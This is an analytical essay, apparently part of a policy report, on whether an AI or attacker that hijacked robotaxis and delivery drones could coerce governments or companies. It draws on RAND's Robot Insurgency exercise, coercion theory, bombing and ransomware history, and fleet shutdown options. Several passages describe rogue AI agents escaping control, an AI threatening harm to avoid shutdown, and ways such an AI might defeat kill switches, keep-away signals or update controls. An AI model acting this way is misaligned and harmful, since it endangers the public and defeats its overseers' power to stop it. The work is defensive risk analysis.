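The largest change might be in how much risk people accept. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for six days, and airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights. Regulators at first kept aircraft out of all ash. As the losses grew, they worked with engine makers to set a concentration that aircraft could safely fly through, and traffic resumed. Airlines have similarly learned to grade bomb threats by how specific and credible they are, and most flights carry on. Moscow's airports, which are within range of armed Ukrainian drones, have closed many times since 2023 but have usually reopened within hours.

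If somebody threatened airports with unarmed drones every week, operators would probably adjust in a similar way. They might keep flights running unless two sensors both detected a drone, or close one runway instead of the whole airport. The 20-minute halt in Washington could be an early example, but Luxembourg's airport closed for hours two days later, so there is no clear trend yet.

A fatal collision would reverse any such adjustment, at least for a while. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States grounded almost all civilian flights for about two days, then let them resume under tighter security. An attacker who wanted to keep airports closed for weeks would therefore need to keep proving that the danger was real. That would require drones that could reliably destroy airliners, and enough of them that some would survive the search after the first crash.

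## The RAND robot insurgency exercise and the question of coercion

If driverless vehicles began attacking people, a government would at first know as little about the danger as an airport manager who closes a runway after one report. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND used to rehearse how senior American officials might respond. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

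### Four rehearsals of one crisis

Each run lasted two hours. Between 11 and 14 players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power suppliers. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks abroad. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents, which have no known motive and never communicate, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

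The 26 deaths in the RAND exercise are part of its script, not a forecast, and the number is modest. At the average death rate for American ramming attacks, about 37 cars could kill that many people, and Waymo has far more than 37 cars in Los Angeles.

The players first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best response depended on the attacker. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. A wrong guess could also lead to a war between the two countries, which would kill far more people than the 26 killed by the vehicles.

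Players also suggested measures that made sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In every run, players asked whether the government could switch off the dangerous machines without switching off everything. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them foreign. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into the machines, because compromised software might ignore an order to stop. In two runs, players worried that putting such switches in many networked products could harm security and civil rights.

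Part of the answer already exists for delivery drones and robotaxis, because a few companies run the fleets and can stop them. Amazon grounded its drones nationwide after two crashed in the rain. But Waymo took hours to suspend its service during the San Francisco blackout, and city dispatchers struggled to get through to the company. Officials would need a faster way to reach the companies, and someone with the authority to order a stop.

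Uncertainty about further attacks made the players more aggressive and willing to accept disruptive preventive measures, though they wanted to know how those measures would affect the economy. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for recovery.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Vermeer (2025) later examined the most extreme of these ideas in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 high-altitude nuclear detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers, while the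 pulses could cripple the power grid that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike. He also considers shutting down the internet and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and expects neither to work reliably.

Those difficulties apply to an AI that has copied itself around the world. A fleet of robotaxis is much easier to stop because it has a known number of vehicles that need charging in known places. Stopping the fleet would take away the AI's means of hurting people on the street, though it would not defeat the AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly divides a framework for responding to AI systems that escape human control into two parts. One covers containing and neutralising the AI, and the other covers preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

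### How much the exercise can show

An exercise like this can show what experienced people would ask for in a crisis and where they would disagree. But the second turn followed a prepared script, so the players could not find out whether their first recommendations would have worked. The exercise also cannot show how likely such an attack is or how many people it would kill, because the designers decided both in advance.

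The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the players in one run were officials, while nine of the 12 in another were junior analysts. RAND altered the scenario slightly between runs and drew its findings from observers' notes. It ran this exercise only four times, compared with ten runs and 119 participants for a scenario about AI-generated viruses, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in another volume of *Infinite Potential*.

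Later exercises have involved more officials. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the same method with groups of 15 to 20 senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

The scenario also leaves out coercion. All four groups chose to fight the AI, but it had never offered them terms. Players asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives, partly so they could communicate with it. A version in which the AI demanded something and promised to release the vehicles in return would be a much better test of whether officials might yield.

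### RAND's warning about robots

In their RAND paper about robots being a software update away from serving an adversary, Vermeer and colleagues consider a wider range of attackers. Their threat table, condensed here, sorts attacks by people using advanced AI according to the attacker and the amount of harm.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
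| Hostile state | threats to leaders and their families | continuing campaign | insurgency using robots | general war using robots |
| Organised group | threats to opposing groups | series of assaults | terror campaign | several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | stalking and extortion | occasional assaults | one mass-casualty attack | none listed |

The table lists possibilities without giving probabilities or numbers of deaths. It covers humanoid robots and weapons as well as taxis and parcel drones. In the text, Vermeer and colleagues add that a misaligned AI could coordinate attacks on the scale they otherwise expect from states.

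The most detailed example is an attack on a large American port. Machines carry explosives to fuel storage tanks while driverless vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from the blast, fire or chemicals, and the country loses the use of a third of its container shipping capacity.

The worst damage in this scenario comes from the explosives and the burning fuel. Vermeer and colleagues do not explain who would supply the explosives, and people would have to do that unless robots had also taken over making and loading them. Without explosives, the captured vehicles could still crash into things and start some fires, but they would contribute mainly by keeping firefighters away.

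The paper also proposes limits on robots, including:

- software updates only while a robot is stationary and plugged in at an authorised station
- no wireless reception except from authorised controllers
- an encrypted channel through which a person can take over
- receivers that make robots keep away from sensitive sites
- limits on speed and strength for some uses
- a ban on weapons on civilian robots, and possibly on large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing.

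The speed limit would reduce a robotaxi's destructive capacity the most. A car physically unable to exceed 25 mph (40 km/h) has at most 15 percent of the kinetic energy it would have at 65 mph, and is much less likely to kill a pedestrian. But such a car would be useless on freeways, and a hijacker could remove a limit that existed only in software by replacing the software.

Several of the other proposals have the same weakness. A keep-away signal works only if the robot obeys it. An encrypted channel for human control would help the owner recover a hijacked car, but an AI that broke into the control centre could use the channel too. Requiring updates to be wired would prevent an intruder from reprogramming cars as they drove, if the hardware enforced the rule. But if the intruder had corrupted the update itself, the cars would still receive it when they returned to charge.

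Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, though they accept that such limits cost money and that inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Parcel drones already fit this principle fairly well, because extra weight and power cost the operator money. But a car has to be heavy and fast enough to carry passengers in traffic, so it will always be able to hurt people.

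### The conditions for coercion

Coercion theory gives a way to judge what the players might have done if the AI had made a demand. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, identify four requirements for coercion, which Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) also use in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* The attacker must make a clear demand and a believable promise to stop, as in Schelling's account. Lonergan and Poznansky think the promise may be the hardest part. The victim must also believe that the attacker can and will carry out the threat, and the expected harm must exceed what the victim would lose by giving in.

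The threat must also be repeatable. Deaths that have already happened give a government a reason for anger but no reason to comply, because compliance cannot undo them. In its simplest form, giving in makes sense only if

C < q × H

where C is the cost of meeting the demand, H is the harm the attacker can still do, and q is the probability that giving in will prevent it. C includes the cost of encouraging others to make similar demands.

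Suppose 1,000 captured robotaxis kill 240 people, as in the rough calculation based on ramming attacks. The owner then disables nine in ten of the cars, so a second attack would kill about 24. If officials think the AI has an even chance of keeping its word, giving in would save 12 lives on average. Few governments would hand over power or release a dangerous AI from control for that. Officials would not decide by this calculation alone, but it shows why shutting the fleet down weakens the threat even if some cars remain.

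### The record of bombing

Governments have endured far more harm than this without conceding. The political scientist Robert Pape studied coercion from the air in *Bombing to Win* (1996), and his 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil* restates the results from 40 air campaigns between the First World War and 1991. He distinguishes punishment, which means hurting civilians or the economy until the government gives in, from denial, which means convincing the government that its military strategy will fail. Pape finds that coercion succeeds mainly through denial and that punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective".

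Vietnam is one of Pape's main examples. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam's support for the insurgency in the South. In 1972 a similar campaign killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, but helped bring the North to negotiate. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft could help to stop.

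The possible exception is Kosovo in 1999, when Serbia gave up control of the province after NATO bombing that killed about 500 Serbian civilians. Pape thinks the threat of a ground invasion is a better explanation. Other scholars have found his categories of bombing too mechanistic, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A campaign can hurt civilians and weaken an army at the same time, so it is hard to tell which effect changed the government's mind.

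Even so, the comparison suggests that an attacker with commandeered taxis would struggle to coerce a country. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, and Britain kept fighting. Hundreds of deaths in one afternoon would badly shock a country at peace, but the United States responded to the far deadlier attacks of 11 September 2001 by going to war.

A captured fleet can be used to punish but is of little use for denial. If the AI demanded that nobody shut it down, denial would mean making the shutdown impossible. Robotaxis could block the road to a data centre for some hours, but they could not stop engineers from cutting its power from elsewhere or soldiers from arriving by helicopter.

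### The record of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have won few political concessions. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen's 2019 paper for the Cato Institute counts 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, or 4 percent, appear to have produced even a temporary concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. *Cyber Strategy*, an earlier book by Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness, gives a success rate of 5.7 percent among 192 episodes. That is also 11 successes, so the later paper's lower rate seems to reflect a longer list of operations, not fewer successes.

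Newsome (2018), reviewing the book, objects that most of these operations were never meant to coerce anyone. Espionage, for example, is meant to go unnoticed. The 11 successes should therefore be compared with the number of attempts at coercion, which is much smaller than the total of 192 episodes. If there were only 20 attempts, 11 successes would be an impressive record. But nobody has shown that the number is that low, and the objection does not affect the finding that the successful attackers had other means of pressure.

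Newsome also disputes the book's classification of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as a failure. Hackers stole and leaked the company's data, damaged its network and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. Cinema chains gave in and then so did Sony, though it later released the film for download. The hackers therefore changed what several companies did, at least for a while.

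Once an attacker announces what he can do in a cyberattack, the victim looks for the weakness and closes it. An attacker with a captured fleet would face the same problem. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that cyber coercion can work under some conditions, but concedes that "secrets cannot coerce".

These studies describe attacks by humans, before AI could do much of the work. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI agents will ease that shortage. An AI might break into many fleets and utilities at once and find new weaknesses as fast as defenders closed the old ones. That would increase the harm it could still threaten (H in the formula), but would do less to make the AI's promises believable.

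Lonergan and Poznansky point out that states often attempt coercion without expecting it to work, because they have no better option. An AI facing shutdown might do the same, and it could hurt people even if its demand failed.

### What the owner can switch off

A fleet's owner can weaken a threat in three main ways. Cutting network access stops new orders from reaching the machines, but a car whose software the attacker has already replaced might keep driving on its own. Cutting power to the chargers is slower but more certain, because a robotaxi can drive around a city for at most about 15 hours on a full battery, and a delivery drone can fly for only minutes. Staff can also lock in any vehicles at a depot.

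Any bargaining must therefore end before the batteries run out, but governments rarely change course within a day. According to Pape, even successful military coercion usually takes nearly as long as fighting the war to its end. If the attacker held the cars back to show restraint, their owner would regain control of some every hour, but using them all at once would leave the attacker with nothing to threaten with.

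An AI could try to escape this problem by attacking with one fleet and claiming to control others that it did not name. Officials would then have to find the compromised fleets or stop every fleet. The players in RAND's exercise feared further attacks of this kind. But stopping every robotaxi and delivery drone in the country for a week would cause fairly little disruption today, because human drivers still handle nearly all rides and deliveries.

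The AI would also have to convince people that it would keep its promise. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to show why this is difficult when one side is growing stronger. In the model, an AI that can't bind itself in advance renegotiates once it has more power, and people who expect this have less reason to accept the first agreement. RAND's scenario also involves many agents, and a promise from one might not restrain the rest.

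AI might eventually make promises easier to believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses ways for AI agents to commit themselves to a course of action, which could help them cooperate but could also make their threats more credible. If an AI could prove it had deleted its access to a fleet, that would be a valuable concession, but it would be hard to verify that the AI had kept no copy and no other way in.

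### Why Colonial Pipeline paid

Disruption has often extracted money from companies, though it rarely changes state policy. On 7 May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can sell the key. Colonial supplies about 45 percent of the fuel on the American East Coast, according to International Business Times. The company itself shut the pipeline down for six days.

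Colonial paid $4.4 million within 24 hours. American authorities advise companies against paying, according to WSVN, because the criminals may not supply a working key and each payment encourages more attacks. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, later told senators he had feared "pandemonium" if the pipeline stayed shut for long. The key helped only "to some degree", according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), and the company was still restoring its systems a month later.

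The case meets most of the conditions for coercion. DarkSide asked for something specific that Colonial could hand over in a day, and the harm would continue until Colonial regained its data. The price was also low. If Blount thought the key had an even chance of working, paying made sense as long as a working key would save the company more than $8.8 million. Ransomware groups also have a commercial reason to keep their promises, since future victims won't pay a group known for sending useless keys.

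The attack coerced the company into paying, but it also led the government to pursue the attackers. JURIST's *DOJ announces recovery of millions paid in ransom to pipeline hackers* (2021) reports that the FBI traced the payment and the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins. That was about 85 percent of the coins, though they were worth only $2.3 million by then because the price had fallen. Axios' *Colonial Pipeline CEO tells Congress paying ransom was "the right choice"* (2021) reports that DarkSide announced it was closing after losing access to its own systems.

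A robotaxi company might also pay to get its fleet back, especially if the attacker approached it privately before anyone was hurt. Baidu's loss of four months' business in Wuhan shows how much such a company has at stake. But it would have less need to pay than Colonial did. A company without backups may be unable to recover encrypted data without paying, whereas a robotaxi company still has the cars and can reinstall their software. Once the attack became public, paying would achieve even less, because regulators would keep the cars off the road until they were satisfied the fault was gone.

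An AI may want money or computing power more than political concessions, and a company can supply both. It would therefore more plausibly use a captured fleet to quietly extort an operator than to give a government an ultimatum.

### Where the leverage might be real

Hostages are the best reason to think a captured fleet could coerce a government now. Waymo usually has about 1,000 cars on the road with riders, and an attacker who seized the whole fleet would hold those passengers. Governments have made large concessions for far fewer people. In 1981 the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian assets in return for 52 hostages, and in 2011 Israel freed 1,027 prisoners for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit.

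Those captors had time, however. Iran held the Americans for 444 days and Hamas held Shalit for more than five years, in places their governments could not easily reach. A robotaxi's passengers would be on a public street in their own country. The car would have to keep moving to keep them inside, but traffic would halt many of the cars within minutes, and police could then break a window. Some passengers would probably die in crashes or while trying to escape, but the attacker would have fewer hostages every hour.

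Vermeer and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which the attacker hijacks a car carrying a particular person or a member of that person's family. An official whose child was in the car might do almost anything the attacker asked. This would need only one vehicle, and the other officials might not know about it. Governments can reduce the risk by keeping people in sensitive posts, and their families, out of driverless cars, and by ensuring that no single person can grant what an attacker is likely to want.

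Dependence on automated delivery could become a stronger means of coercion than the threat of violence. Switching the fleet off would stop violent attacks, but it would cause the very harm threatened if the threat were loss of service. Colonial had this problem, so shutting its own pipeline did not free it from the pressure to pay. A city would be in a similar position if it got most of its food and medicine from driverless vehicles and had few human drivers left. Vermeer and colleagues make a related point about repairs, since the trained people needed to restore services might be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs.

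No American city is close to that today. An Amazon customer whose delivery does not arrive can go to a shop. Hospitals that receive blood by drone have more to lose, particularly in parts of Rwanda where the roads are slow, but they can keep larger stocks and send a driver in an emergency. A government that wanted to avoid Colonial's position would have to pay for spare vans and drivers it seldom used, and might be tempted to save the money.

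A fleet could also add to the harm from another attack. In San Francisco, stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance without anyone intending it. If an AI also started fires, cut off the water supply or released a disease, similar delays across a city could kill many people. RAND's exercise combined vehicles with water and power systems, and its port scenario used vehicles to block the emergency services.

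This may be the most effective use of a captured fleet, but most of the leverage would come from the other attack. A government that gave in would do so because of the threat of disease or a long blackout, which the robotaxis would only make somewhat worse. Crews can also tow or push blocking vehicles aside, and hospitals and fire stations could prepare by keeping bulldozers or heavy tow trucks nearby.

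Much larger fleets could change the answer. Vermeer and colleagues expect robots to eventually vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would not be enough by themselves, because one company could still stop them all. Millions of privately owned cars and household robots would be harder to stop, because they would charge at home and many might carry computers powerful enough to run an advanced AI without a network connection. The advantages of a fleet owner would then largely disappear, since no company could lock the depot or cut the power.

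In those circumstances an AI could repeat its attacks for weeks, and people could not avoid the machines by staying off the street. It would still need either a flaw shared by many different models or a large number of separate flaws. Governments can make such attacks less likely by requiring manufacturers to use separate networks and to fit a manual switch that disconnects the motors. Both measures are cheapest before the machines go on sale, when the public also has the least reason to demand them.
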